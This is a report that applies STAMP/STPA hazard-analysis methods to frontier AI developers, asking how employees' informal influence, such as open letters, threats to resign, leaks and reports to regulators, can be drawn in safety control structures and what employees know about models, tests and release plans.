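# Representing informal employee influence in safety control structures for AI developers

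## Safety control structures and where employees already appear in them

A safety control structure is a diagram that shows who or what keeps each part of a hazardous system within safe limits. Boxes stand for people, organisations and machines, while arrows show instructions going down the page and information going up. Engineers have drawn them for aviation, public water supplies and hospital surgery, and an analyst can draw one for an AI developer.

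An AI company's staff are hard to place on a safety control structure diagram. Most of them have no formal authority (a recognised right to decide or to give binding instructions) over which models the company trains and releases. But they sign open letters, resign, leak documents and report to regulators, and sometimes the company changes course. Informal influence is the ability to change a decision without formal authority over it. Judging whether a control structure has room for this influence requires knowing how the diagrams work and which employees already appear on them.

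### Safety as a control problem

Safety control structure diagrams are part of STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an account of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because she thought the older accounts no longer worked. Those accounts describe an accident as a chain of failures. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts under pressure. If accidents happen this way, engineers prevent them by breaking the chain with stronger parts, barriers and backups.

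Some accidents have no such chain because no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander was designed to shut down its descent engines when sensors on its legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal for that design. The software interpreted these signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The legs, sensors and software all met their specifications, but nothing on the spacecraft enforced the rule that the engines stay on until landing.

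Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls a rule of this kind a safety constraint and makes it the basic unit of her model. She treats safety as a property of the whole system that arises from how its parts interact, and holds that accidents happen when the constraints are not enforced well enough. A broken part is one way enforcement can fail. An O-ring leaked in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but under this model the analyst must also ask why the design relied on that seal, and why managers launched after engineers had voiced concern about the O-rings in cold weather.

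### One loop, four conditions, four ways to go wrong

A thermostat is about the simplest case of enforcement. The thermostat is the controller, and the temperature of the room is the controlled process. When the room is colder than the chosen setting, the thermostat switches on a heating element. Switching it on is a control action, and the heating element is the actuator, through which the action affects the process. A sensor provides feedback by measuring the rising temperature. The thermostat turns the heating off when the room reaches the chosen setting.

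Leveson takes from control theory four conditions that any controller has to meet, whether it is a device, a person or a ministry:

- The goal condition: the controller has a goal, such as a setting to maintain. In STAMP the goals are the safety constraints.
- The action condition: the controller can affect the state of the system.
- The observability condition: the controller can find out what state the system is in.
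- The model condition: the controller is, or contains, a model of the system.

A controller's process model is its set of beliefs about the state of the process and how the process responds to action. A thermostat needs only a temperature, a setting and perhaps a rule or two about how rooms warm up, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger model. A controller acts on the model and never directly on the facts, so a false model can lead a competent, well-meaning person to do something dangerous. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring thinking the car deck doors were shut when they were open.

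Control actions become unsafe in four ways. Leveson and Thomas illustrate them with the automatic brakes of an airliner:

- The controller does not provide the action: the brakes do not come on after landing.
- The controller provides the action and the action itself causes the hazard: the brakes come on during a normal takeoff.
- The action comes too early, too late or out of order: the brakes come on too long after touchdown.
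- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

They hold that no fifth category exists, though these four have subdivisions (the brakes may be applied too weakly, or more on one side than the other). An analyst cannot call a control action unsafe without stating the context, since braking is necessary during a landing but may be dangerous during a takeoff. An unsafe action stays on the list even if there is a safeguard elsewhere, because the method considers the worst case. The airliner has a second, manual braking system, for example, but the failure of the automatic brakes is still listed. By the same reasoning, an analyst of an AI company could not remove a reckless release decision from the list on the grounds that the staff would probably protest.

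### The steps of the analysis

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on STAMP. It has four steps, each using the output of the one before.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst lists the losses that stakeholders refuse to accept, then the hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A release of radioactive material from a power station is a hazard. The direction of the wind is an outside condition. Turning each hazard around gives a constraint: the station must not release the material.
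2. Model the control structure, with its controllers, control actions, feedback and controlled processes.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, using the four kinds above, and trace each one to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. These explain how an unsafe control action could come about, for instance through a false process model or late feedback, and also how a good control action could fail to have any effect.

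For an AI developer, the first step might identify this hazard: "a model on public release gives users working instructions for a biological weapon". (This example is not from the handbook.) "Employees are afraid to speak" describes a possible cause, so it belongs in a loss scenario rather than the list of hazards. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes as hazards and give "operator is distracted" as an example of the error. Employees' fear will appear in a loss scenario only if the second step has put employees on the diagram in some form.

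In the comparisons that the handbook mentions, STPA found every causal scenario that traditional techniques such as fault trees found, and many more. But Leveson and Thomas are advocates of the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details. More importantly for this report, a comparison with fault trees doesn't test how well STPA handles informal employee influence, such as signing letters.

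### From one loop to a hierarchy

Real systems stack many control loops. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew commands the aircraft's automation, and the automation operates the physical equipment, with reports coming back up at every level. The automation is both the controller of the brakes and a controlled process for the crew. Leveson and Thomas diagram such systems so that each entity has control and authority over the entities immediately below it. Downward arrows are control actions and upward arrows are feedback.

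An arrow in a control structure means that a way of sending an instruction exists, not that the instruction will be obeyed. Arrows may skip levels, and several controllers may act on the same process without having any authority over each other. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that control does not imply a strict military structure, because policies, procedures, shared values and other parts of an organisation's culture also control behaviour. Leveson counts even self-interest as a social control. She reports one explanation for the financial crisis of 2009, which is that investment banks removed the personal stake that had restrained individual bankers when they went public, while the shareholders who now carried the risk had little control over the people taking it.

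STAMP's broad notion of control does not fully fit the strict layout of its diagrams. If height on the page represents authority, a regulator has an obvious place and a shared value has none, although both shape what people do. Informal employee influence is also harder to show in a diagram than to account for in STAMP as a theory of accidents.

### The general diagram of a regulated industry

Leveson gives a general diagram of the control structure in a safety-critical American industry such as air transport. The diagram has two columns, one for developing the system and one for operating it, and their top layers are much the same.

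Congress and other legislatures are at the top of the control structure. They issue legislation and get feedback through government reports, lobbying, hearings and news of accidents. The level below is a single box containing government regulatory agencies, industry associations, user associations, unions, insurance companies and courts. Company management receives regulations, standards, certification, legal penalties and case law from this box. Management gives a safety policy, standards and resources to project and operations managers, who report back on status, risks and incidents.

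Lower in the development column, project managers set safety standards for the designers, and the designers pass constraints and test requirements to the people who build and check the components. In the operations column, work instructions go down to the operating process, where human controllers and an automated controller run the physical equipment. Between the columns, developers pass their operating assumptions to operators, and operators send back problem reports.

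Employees appear throughout this diagram, though mostly not labelled as employees. The human controllers at the bottom, the designers and the testers are all employees. Employees also write much of the feedback inside the company, including problem reports, change requests and hazard analyses. Leveson lists the *Challenger* engineers' concern about cold weather among several instances of feedback that the organisation did not handle adequately.

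Leveson includes whistleblowers in both columns, on the upward arrow from the company to the box with the regulators, alongside items such as change reports and, on the operations side, accident and incident reports. This placement treats a whistleblower as a source of information, so any change in the company's conduct has to come from whoever receives it. If the regulator has no power over the hazard, or does not exist, the information reaches no one who can act on it. The arrow also starts at company management, whereas a whistleblower often works below management and goes around it. An analyst could show this with an arrow from the staff straight to the regulator, since arrows are allowed to skip levels.

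Unions are the other group named, and they sit above company management, alongside regulators, courts and insurers. Leveson explains that "union demands and collective bargaining" may produce safety-related constraints on operations or manufacturing. Employees can therefore send information up as whistleblowers and send constraints down through a union.

Every body in the box has some standing means of imposing a constraint, including those without state power. Insurers set terms, trade associations publish standards, courts give judgments, and unions can negotiate agreements that bind the employer. Forty engineers who sign a letter have no such means, and a month later they may no longer exist as a group. The presence of non-state bodies in the box therefore does not by itself justify adding organised pressure from staff. Leveson's remark also concerns operations and manufacturing. It leaves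 open whether a workforce can constrain the decision to develop or release a product at all, which is the question that matters for AI companies.

The method allows analysts to add to the diagram. Leveson says that each system needs a model with its own specific features. She does not consider even government regulation necessary, provided that responsibility for safety is distributed appropriately. She prefers that company management take responsibility itself, since it directly controls design and operations.

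### The formal layers of an AI developer

The table below applies these conventions to a frontier AI developer, a company that trains some of the most capable models. It is a generic sketch and leaves out a good deal, including investors, cloud providers and courts. The report later discusses published control diagrams for AI and what belongs on one.

| Layer | Control actions it sends down | Feedback it receives |
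|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Statutes, funding and powers for regulators | Regulators' reports, testimony, news of incidents |
| Regulator | Rules, demands for information, penalties | Company filings, incident reports, whistleblowers |
| Board | Appointment and dismissal of the chief executive, approval of company policy | Executives' reports, audits |
| Executives | Budgets, staffing, decisions to train and release models | Test results, incident reports, sales figures |
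| Safety and product teams | Training runs, code, access limits, conditions for release | Evaluations, monitoring logs, complaints from users |
| Models | Actions on whatever software the model operates | Results of those actions |

Two of the rows are more complicated than they appear. Safety teams and product teams share a layer, and whether one has any control over the other depends on the company's rules. A safety team that must sign off before a release holds a control action, but if executives only read its findings and decide for themselves, those findings are feedback. Models resemble the aircraft automation. The teams above control them, and a model that runs programs or sends messages also controls something itself.

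The controlled process of most interest for studying staff influence is the set of decisions about training and release, rather than the process at the bottom of the table. Executives make these decisions, and nearly everyone who might want to change them is lower in the control structure.

### Assigned role and informal influence

A software engineer at such a company might approve a colleague's change to the code that filters a model's answers. The company's rules give reviewers this power, and the change cannot go live until a reviewer approves it. Later that day, she might sign an open letter asking the company to postpone the model's release. She has the same knowledge and is worried about the same hazard, but no rule requires anyone to act on the letter, and any delay would be the executives' choice.

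An employee who approves a change is performing an assigned role, while an employee who signs a letter is exercising informal influence. STPA can handle the approval without adjustment, because an analyst can ask what happens if the reviewer approves a bad change, rejects a good one, or answers too late. Informal actions such as signing the letter still need a representation. The analysis should classify actions rather than people, because linking both actions to a single box labelled "employees" would make the letter appear to carry some of the approval's authority.

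Even very junior employees can hold formal authority. Leveson and colleagues discuss aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking seaman can abort a landing. The navy can safely grant this authority because aborting a landing is almost always safe there, and judging when to do so takes no knowledge of the wider situation. Aborting is less clearly safe at a busy airport, where a pilot who breaks off a landing avoids one danger but may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. An AI company could give its engineers a similar power, such as the right to halt a training run, and anyone who used it would be acting in an assigned role. Whether a halt is as harmless as an aborted landing on a carrier would need checking case by case.

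There are reasons to push authority downwards in this way. Leveson observes that standards can take years to develop or change, and that when technology moves quickly the lower levels may have to add to or modify the controls passed down from above. A company that arranges this in advance has delegated authority, whereas engineers who do it on their own, through a petition or a refusal to work on a project, are using informal influence, even if the purpose is the same.

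Some employee actions have both formal and informal features. A safety researcher assigned to assess a model acts within her role when she writes that it is unfit for release, but not if she then sends the same document to a journalist. A report through an internal hotline is formal feedback because the hotline is an assigned channel, though the person reporting has no say in what follows. The law may protect an employee who reports to a regulator from dismissal, but this gives her no authority over the company's decision. Employees also have a right to resign, which covers only their own labour. In all of these cases, the working test is whether a recognised rule makes the action binding on the decision being analysed.

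The drawing conventions make some informal influence hard to represent. Employees sit below executives in the diagram, so the letter is an upward arrow, which by default means feedback. That fits a letter whose signers only want to inform the executives. It fits badly when the signers want to make the executives change a decision and will escalate if they do not. Whether such signers count as controllers depends on Leveson and Thomas's tests for who controls whom.

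## Deciding whether employees count as controllers

Leveson and Thomas give analysts several tests for working out who controls whom. They had pilots, brakes and managers in mind. Applying the tests to an open letter takes care because the tests do not all give the same answer.

### Purpose, supervision and authority

Leveson and Thomas caution that being able to trigger a response is not the same as having control. A command can make a valve open, and a high temperature reading can make a controller switch on a fan, but the reading is only feedback, so the thermometer that produces it is not a controller.

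Purpose is a better guide to whether employees count as controllers. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal, while a person or a sensor can provide feedback without knowing the goal. Control also typically involves supervision. The controller monitors whatever is below it, has better information or is better able to judge how things are going, and intervenes when a higher-level goal is at risk. Control is also closely related to authority.

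Their example is air traffic control, where ground controllers issue instructions that pilots generally have to obey. When a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, and the pilot may disobey an instruction if the safety of the flight requires it, because pilots have final authority over their own aircraft. The pilot still doesn't control air traffic control, because the pilot cannot give it orders and does not manage the airspace. The emergency call therefore counts as feedback, however large its effects.

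An engineer who signs an open letter is in a weaker position than this pilot in one way, because no rule requires executives to respond. But the engineer's purpose is closer to a controller's, because the engineer wants to change the executives' decision, while the pilot wants help with one aircraft and leaves managing the airspace to others.

Whether executives ignore a letter or give in to it doesn't show whether its signers have control either. Control is different from obedience, and Leveson and Thomas add that people sometimes should disregard a control action to prevent a loss.

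The tests also don't strictly define a controller. Leveson and Thomas say that control actions always serve a goal. They say that control typically involves supervision and is closely related to authority, but not that it requires either. The tests therefore don't determine whether a group with a clear purpose, some ability to monitor the company and no authority is a controller.

In the handbook's chapter on organisations, Leveson adds three standard management requirements to the control loop: responsibility, authority and accountability. In ordinary usage, responsibility is the duty to make sure something happens, authority is the right to act on it, and accountability means having to answer for the result. A head of deployment at an AI company might have all three for a release. Engineers who organise a letter have none, even if they feel responsible. The company might discipline them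 for signing, but that does not make them answerable for whether the model was safe.

In the same chapter, Leveson addresses companies that repeatedly put the schedule ahead of technical judgement. She proposes an independent technical authority, separate paths for raising technical risks, and someone above the project manager to resolve conflicts. If an AI company adopted this, some of its engineers would become ordinary controllers with an assigned role, while the rest would still have only informal influence.

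### Six staff actions

Leveson's four conditions for control cover goals, action, observability and a model of the process, but not authority. Stringfellow's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Accident Analysis and Hazard Analysis for Human and Organizational Factors*, supervised by Leveson, uses a similar list for control loops made up of people. The human controller must have correctly prioritised goals, an ability to affect the process, and a good enough mental model of it. Stringfellow adds that people need a model of the organisation, so that they know whom to approach with a problem, which channels work, and which changes are politically feasible. This knowledge matters most to staff without authority, who can use only persuasion and pressure.

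The table applies both sets of criteria to six employee actions. Leveson and Thomas do not discuss any of these actions, so the entries are judgements about typical cases, and analysts should expect exceptions.

| Staff action | Goal | Means of affecting the decision | Observability | Process model | Supervision | Authority over the decision | Closest role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal concern report | Often only to inform | None unless the recipient acts | Depends on getting a reply | Good on the tests, weaker on executives' plans | No | None | Feedback |
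| Open letter | A stated demand | Embarrassment, hint of departures | Good if the company answers publicly | Varies widely among signers | Rarely | None | Feedback, or weak controller if signers can escalate |
| Collective threat to resign | A stated demand | Loss of staff the company needs | Good while they still work there | Good on staffing, weaker on the board's reasons | Partly: the group can watch and renew the threat | None, only over their own labour | Weak controller |
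| Single resignation | Often unclear | Small unless the person is hard to replace | Poor after leaving | Good at first, soon out of date | No | None, only over own labour | Feedback or pressure |
| Press leak | Varies | Depends on who reacts | Good on public reaction, poor on internal decisions | Good on the leaked matter, poor on the reaction | No | None | Sensor for outsiders |
| Report to a regulator | Usually enforcement | Depends on the regulator's powers | Poor once filed | Good on the facts, often poor on the law | Only by the regulator | None, though the regulator may have it | Sensor for the regulator |

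The collective threat comes closest to control. If the group stays together, can see what the company does, and would be hard to replace, the threat meets all four of Leveson's conditions but still fails the handbook's test of authority. A single resignation is much weaker, partly because the employee can resign only once and cannot observe the process afterwards. The entries for observability and process model depend more on the person than on the action. For example, a security engineer and a salesperson who sign the same letter have very different views of the hazard.

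### Is the hierarchy a fair picture?

Writers on management have long described control in organisations as more complicated than the downward flow that the test of authority assumes. In the textbook chapter *Control*, John Child defines control as a process by which management "or other groups" get activities to turn out as they want. He says that workers, technical staff and professional employees all attempt it, and that the result can be resistance and counter-control against management's aims. He suggests that employees accept managers' power partly because they could oppose its misuse collectively, or quit.

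Child also explains why some staff have more of this power than others. A company urgently needs its support staff when its IT system fails, and managers cannot easily arrange substitutes because they cannot predict the failure. The few engineers who can keep a large training run going might have similar power over an AI company. Child treats control as a matter of degree, so the idea of a weak controller has a clear meaning.

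He also gives a reason for caution by distinguishing strategic control, which covers an organisation's capital, assets and overall direction, from operational control, which covers how people do their jobs. Top management usually has the largest share of power because it controls the strategic resources, and ordinary members seldom take part in setting the organisation's objectives. Employees at an AI developer have most of their leverage over daily work, but releasing a frontier model is closer to a strategic decision. A credible threat of mass resignation can turn their operational leverage into strategic leverage, though a letter with no consequence attached may not.

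Lintern and Kugler (2017), in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, argue that the exchanges between levels in Leveson's model are too formal and rational, and leave out the thinking that makes an organisation work. They contrast the model with mindfulness, the term management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use for staying alert to changing details, deferring to expertise and constantly considering what could fail. They consider rules brittle. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted heavy locks to cockpit doors, and in 2015 a Germanwings pilot used such a lock to keep his colleague out and crashed the aircraft.

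Two of their points bear on informal influence. First, an analyst can identify a hazard without knowing what to change to reduce it. For example, removing predators from an ecosystem may have no lasting effect on their numbers, while changing the food supply of their prey does. Similarly, an analyst who finds a reckless release decision still has to find out what would change it, which might be the prospect of losing staff rather than another policy. Second, hazard analysis adds no protection against dangers that people can already see but ignore. Employees often turn to letters and leaks in this situation.

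Parts of the criticism go too far. Lintern and Kugler portray Leveson's answer to complacency as enforcing procedures. But Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) had already written in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that operators sometimes prevent accidents by breaking the rules, and that they can understand a system more accurately than its designers do. Mindfulness also explains little about what happens when attentive engineers and unmoved executives disagree about a release. Lintern and Kugler themselves want to keep the hierarchy and add mindfulness to it.

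Cowley and Denyer (2016), in *The Safety Leadership Paradox*, similarly consider command and control incomplete, though not completely wrong. They recount a study of American aircraft carriers by the political scientist Todd La Porte. Authority on board was mostly hierarchical, but it shifted towards whoever had the relevant skill as the pace of operations increased. A study of aircraft carriers is not enough to assume that AI companies behave the same way. If they do, a diagram drawn during a quiet period would understate the engineers' influence during an incident. The analyst could draw one diagram for quiet periods and another for incidents.

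STAMP defines control broadly enough to include culture as well as commands. This definition predates Lintern and Kugler's paper, but it offers a reply to the charge of rigidity. Dulac and colleagues even say that the social and organisational context at least partly controls all behaviour. This lets the theory include employees, but if every influence is control, the word no longer distinguishes a threat to resign from the general mood in the office.

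Employee influence clearly counts as control in this broad sense, but mostly not in the narrow sense that the handbook uses to decide where boxes and arrows go. Under either sense, an analyst still has to work out how to draw forty engineers who object to a release.

### Five ways to draw the same employees

Suppose those forty engineers want their company to postpone releasing a model because the company hasn't finished testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. An analyst could represent them in five ways. More than one may apply to the same person, since people can occupy several places in a control structure. For example, Stringfellow describes a software engineer who is an actuator from the project manager's point of view but a controller from the junior programmers'.

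An analyst can represent the engineers' influence as a feedback channel by drawing an upward arrow from them to the executives and labeling it with the content, such as "unfinished test results". This helps the analyst ask whether the warning arrives, whether it comes before the decision, and whether middle managers soften it. But the arrow leaves out the engineers' demand. If executives fully understand the warning and release the model anyway, the channel has worked perfectly, and the diagram doesn't show that they refused the demand.

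An analyst can represent the engineers as a weak controller, with their own box beside the executives' box and an arrow to the release decision. Leveson and Thomas mention that when two controllers share a process, responsibility often becomes diffuse and each controller makes assumptions about what the other will do. Executives may cut back on testing because they expect staff to object if anything looks wrong, while staff may assume that executives have seen results that staff haven't. Treating the engineers as a controller also makes the analyst ask when the engineers' own action would be unsafe.

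The drawback is that a box looks permanent and official. A reader might take the engineers for a standing committee with the power to stop a release. The label on the arrow should therefore name an action the engineers can take, such as "threaten to withdraw labour", rather than the result they want. An online guide titled *stpa introduction* proposes a more systematic version, in which the analyst tags every control action and feedback channel in a social system on a scale from coercion to deliberative legitimacy. The guide is on a personal website and is much less authoritative than the handbook, but the tags take little effort to add and keep a threat from looking like an order.

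If engineers give information about the company to a regulator, the analyst can show the engineers as a sensor for that outside controller. This raises the question of whether the regulator has any power over the release. If the engineers leak to a newspaper instead, the newspaper cannot block the release either. The analyst then has to name who would act on the story, perhaps a legislator or a large customer, and extend the arrow to that party.

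Unlike a mechanical sensor, an employee chooses what to disclose and when. Stringfellow points out that human sensors have mental models, which may not match the controller's. They also need to know whether to volunteer information or wait to be asked. If an engineer expects the regulator to ask, and the regulator expects the engineer to call, the information can go unreported for a long time.

**The analyst can treat employee influence as pressure on how executives decide.** The handbook calls a controller's decision-making process its control algorithm. Under this option, the engineers get no box, and the analyst records their likely reaction as a factor in the executives' algorithm, next to revenue and competition. Only this option captures influence that works by anticipation, as when executives drop a plan because they expect a revolt, even though nobody ever writes a letter. It also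 shows that staff pressure can favour a release as well as oppose one. But it omits the engineers' side, including what they believe, how they coordinate and whether they are mistaken.

The analyst may also treat the engineers' protest as part of the environment outside the system, like the wind around a power station. This is a good way to test the formal controls, since the analyst can assume that no one protests and see whether the unsafe release still goes ahead. But Leveson and Thomas recommend that the system boundary include whatever the system's designers have some control over. A company cannot control whether engineers object, but it controls their contracts, and Child cites contractual limits on disclosure as one way managers prevent unapproved actions. Treating the engineers as part of the environment would leave gagging clauses out of the analysis.

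The choice should depend on how the action is supposed to work. An analyst can ask these questions in order about each action and stop at the first yes:

1. Does a recognised rule make the action binding on the decision? Then the employee has an assigned role and is an ordinary controller.
2. Does the action work only if someone outside the company uses a power of their own? Draw a sensor for that outside controller.
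3. Have the employees made a demand, attached a consequence that they can carry out, and kept some means of seeing whether the company complies? Draw a weak controller.
4. Are they giving information to someone who can act on it? Draw a feedback channel.
5. Do executives adjust their decisions to what staff might do, without any particular action? Add pressure to the executives' control algorithm.
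6. If every answer is no, leave the employees in the environment and write down the reason.

This rule extends the method, and no published trial has tested it. Question 3 is the hardest to answer, because outsiders can rarely tell whether a threat is credible. An analyst who is unsure can draw the engineers both as a feedback channel and as a weak controller, and compare the resulting scenarios. The answers can also change over a few weeks. The engineers might begin with an internal report, move on to a joint threat and end by calling a regulator, and each step needs its own arrow.

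### When feedback is the wrong label

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference to the results. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will skip it when listing unsafe control actions in the third step of STPA, but will find the same scenarios when considering missing and delayed feedback in the fourth step.

This reasoning works for an internal concern report, which has its effect only through the information it contains, but it works less well for a threat to resign. If the forty engineers stay silent and the company releases the model, an analyst who drew them as a feedback channel will look for information the executives lacked. If the executives had already read the test results, that search will miss the problem, which is that they had no reason to care about the results or faced no consequences for ignoring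 them.

Threats that staff ought not to make are even easier to miss. Suppose the executives postpone a release for good safety reasons, and hundreds of employees who own shares threaten to leave unless it goes ahead. The executives have all the information they need, but they still make the unsafe decision. The threat was sincere, accurate and prompt, so checking whether the feedback was false or late would reveal no problem.

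Timing causes a similar problem. A group of employees might end its campaign when the company promises more tests, and the company might then quietly drop them. Analysts who treat the group as a controller have to consider what happens if the pressure stops too soon, because this is one of the four kinds of unsafe control action. Nothing prompts them to consider it if they treat the group's demands as feedback.

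A careful analyst might still find some of these scenarios, because the fourth step also covers flaws in how a controller makes decisions, and "executives give in to staff pressure" would fit there. These cases also do not refute Leveson and Thomas, who say "usually". But the example they give to support their reassurance concerns only missing and delayed signals, and it does not extend to coercion.

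The label also affects what the analyst recommends. If the threat to resign is labelled feedback, the analyst will naturally recommend that executives be required to hear staff objections before they decide. If it is labelled a control action, the analyst will also ask what the company needs to withstand it. The board may need a way to uphold a safety delay during a staff revolt, and the company may need to keep its models secure after losing half of its security team. The simplest precaution is to put every staff action that carries a threat through the third step, whether it is labelled feedback or a control action.

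## Describing what employees know

Whether employees' threat to resign makes a release safer depends largely on whether they are right about the model and the company. An analyst who draws employees as a weak controller therefore has to write down their process model, as for any other controller. The analyst also has to do this for employees who appear on the diagram only as a feedback channel, since their beliefs affect what they report.

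Leveson says every process model must contain the required relationships among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways the process can change. The forty engineers, for example, might believe that the biological weapons tests must finish before release, that they are half done, and that executives will wait if enough senior people might leave. They could easily be right about the tests but wrong about how executives will respond.

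How much detail a controller needs depends on its position. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well the staff maintain its safety equipment, while the chief executive needs less detail about each refinery and a broader view of them all. Employees of an AI company tend to know one model or product in detail but only roughly understand the decision they want to change.

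### Six variables and four groups

Leveson and Thomas, in the *STPA Handbook*, tell analysts to look for beliefs about past and present states, predictions, other controllers, sensors and actuators, among other things. For staff at an AI developer, six variables cover most of this:

- Model capabilities: what the model can do, including things nobody intended.
- Test results: what evaluators have measured and which tests they have not finished.
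- State of safeguards: whether filters, monitoring and containment work at present.
- Release plans: who will get the model, and when.
- Management's intentions: what executives want and what would change their minds.
- Colleagues' willingness to act: how many would sign a letter, refuse work or leave.

The last variable is a belief about the employees' own actuator. A group that overestimates its support may make a threat it can't carry out.

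Several of these variables need more than yes-or-no values. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review to advance. OpenAI also says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A belief about release plans should therefore name a stage and allow for a model that the company has built but decided to withhold.

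A description of an employee's beliefs about safeguards also needs to specify the stage of development they concern. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. An evaluator who has spent a month attacking the sandbox may know little about the protections on the finished product.

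The table lists each group's usual sources and how old its information can get before newer information replaces it. The ages are rough estimates for a large developer, and an analyst with access to staff should replace them with what staff report.

| Variable | Safety evaluators | Capability researchers | Product staff | Former employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Own tests; days, or until the next version | Training results; hours to days on their own project, months on others | Internal use, launch briefings; weeks | Memory, then public releases; months |
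| Test results | Own logs; days | Evaluators' summaries; weeks | Launch summaries; weeks | Published safety reports; months, with nothing on unreleased models |
| State of safeguards | Attempts to break them; days to weeks | Limits on their own tools; weeks | User complaints, live monitoring; hours for products, weeks for internal models | News of incidents; months |
| Release plans | Review deadlines; days to weeks | Changes in staffing and computing power; weeks | Launch calendar; days | Press reports, contacts; weeks to months |
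| Management's intentions | What happened to earlier findings; weeks to months | Budgets, company meetings; weeks | Sales targets, launch decisions; weeks | Public statements, contacts; months |
| Colleagues' willingness to act | Talk within the team, petitions; days in a crisis | Talk within the project, petitions; days in a crisis | Company chat, petitions; weeks | Private contacts, public letters; weeks to months |

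The age of an employee's information matters only relative to how fast the variable it describes changes. Information from three weeks ago may still be useful for understanding a chief executive's priorities but useless for understanding a model in the middle of training.

The analyst should also record what each group assumes when it hears nothing. Leveson and Thomas warn that missing feedback is especially dangerous if a controller substitutes a default value. A product manager who has heard nothing about a test may wrongly assume that the model passed, and an evaluator who has had no reply to a report may wrongly assume that executives don't care.

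### Why "employees" should seldom be one box

Suppose a model fails a containment test. The evaluators know about the failure, the capability researchers are the hardest to replace, and the product staff are numerous enough to make a petition look impressive. If the analyst draws a single box labelled "employees", they appear to be one group with knowledge, leverage and numbers. No group in the company has all three unless the evaluators can tell the others what they know and persuade them to act on it.

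In *An agent-based approach for structured modeling, analysis and improvement of safety culture*, Sharpanskykh and Stroeve (2011) make a related criticism of earlier models of safety culture, including one by Leveson and colleagues. Those models assign a single value to things that vary from person to person, such as fear of reporting or perceived risk, so they may miss the effects of individual differences. Sharpanskykh and Stroeve instead simulated individual air traffic controllers deciding whether to report incidents. Reporting was compulsory, but experts believed that controllers did not properly report every incident they noticed.

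The researchers also collected reasons why reporting goes wrong from surveys, interviews and earlier research. Some people distrust promises of confidentiality or fear a reputation as a trouble-maker. Feedback on past incidents arrives late or not at all, and some of the people who need to know about a changed procedure never hear of it. The researchers studied a duty to file reports rather than protest, and their work doesn't tell an analyst how many boxes to draw in a control structure, but it does give a reason to start with several.

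A workable rule is to split a group when its members differ enough on some variable to act differently. Splitting also lets the analyst record what one group believes about another. Leveson describes the loss of a Titan/Centaur rocket and its satellite after a typing error in a tape of data for the flight software. Each developer thought someone else was testing the software with the actual tape, but nobody was. In an AI company, researchers might likewise believe that evaluators have tested the final version of a model when the evaluators have tested only an earlier one.

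A single box can represent all employees when they are acting on the same information. For example, if a company publicly announces a military contract and staff object to it on principle, the evaluators don't know much more about the issue than the sales team does.

### What limits the information

Some employees never receive the information because the company restricts it. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described a system at OpenAI in 2025 called "information tenting", under which only staff formally admitted to a project could see or discuss it. The company developed o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, in an isolated offline environment. Even senior staff could not see into each other's projects. A ban on discussion hides test results and also prevents engineers from finding out which colleagues share their worries about a project.

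Access was much looser elsewhere at the same company. In *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts can be true, so an analyst should ask about access project by project. The analyst also should not assume that employees who can see code can see test results or release plans.

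OpenAI's staff had complained for years that security was too weak. They worried that foreign governments could obtain the company's technology. The concern was plausible, since in October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The tighter access these employees asked for would protect the models from theft, but employees would also know less about each other's work, so fewer of them could notice a reckless project. A company could reduce this trade-off by giving some evaluators access to every restricted project.

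A correct belief about a safeguard can quickly become false if staff can change the safeguard without a new check. In the same Reuters report, three people said that employees often modified the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test models, and that nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews such tools regularly.

Employees may also have access to far more than they can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They have instead started building tools to monitor the agents. These findings come from a company's study of itself, but they are a reason not to count everything on an employee's screen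 as something the employee knows.

Employees often fill gaps in what they know with rumour. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two new models. According to NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, management's explanation to staff changed several times. Some heard that foreign companies might gain access to the models, while others later heard about a serious security vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Executives had received less than 90 minutes' notice, so the explanation may have changed because they were confused themselves rather than because they were hiding something. Staff could not easily tell which. An analyst should record when an employee's belief rests on rumour, even if the belief later proves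 correct.

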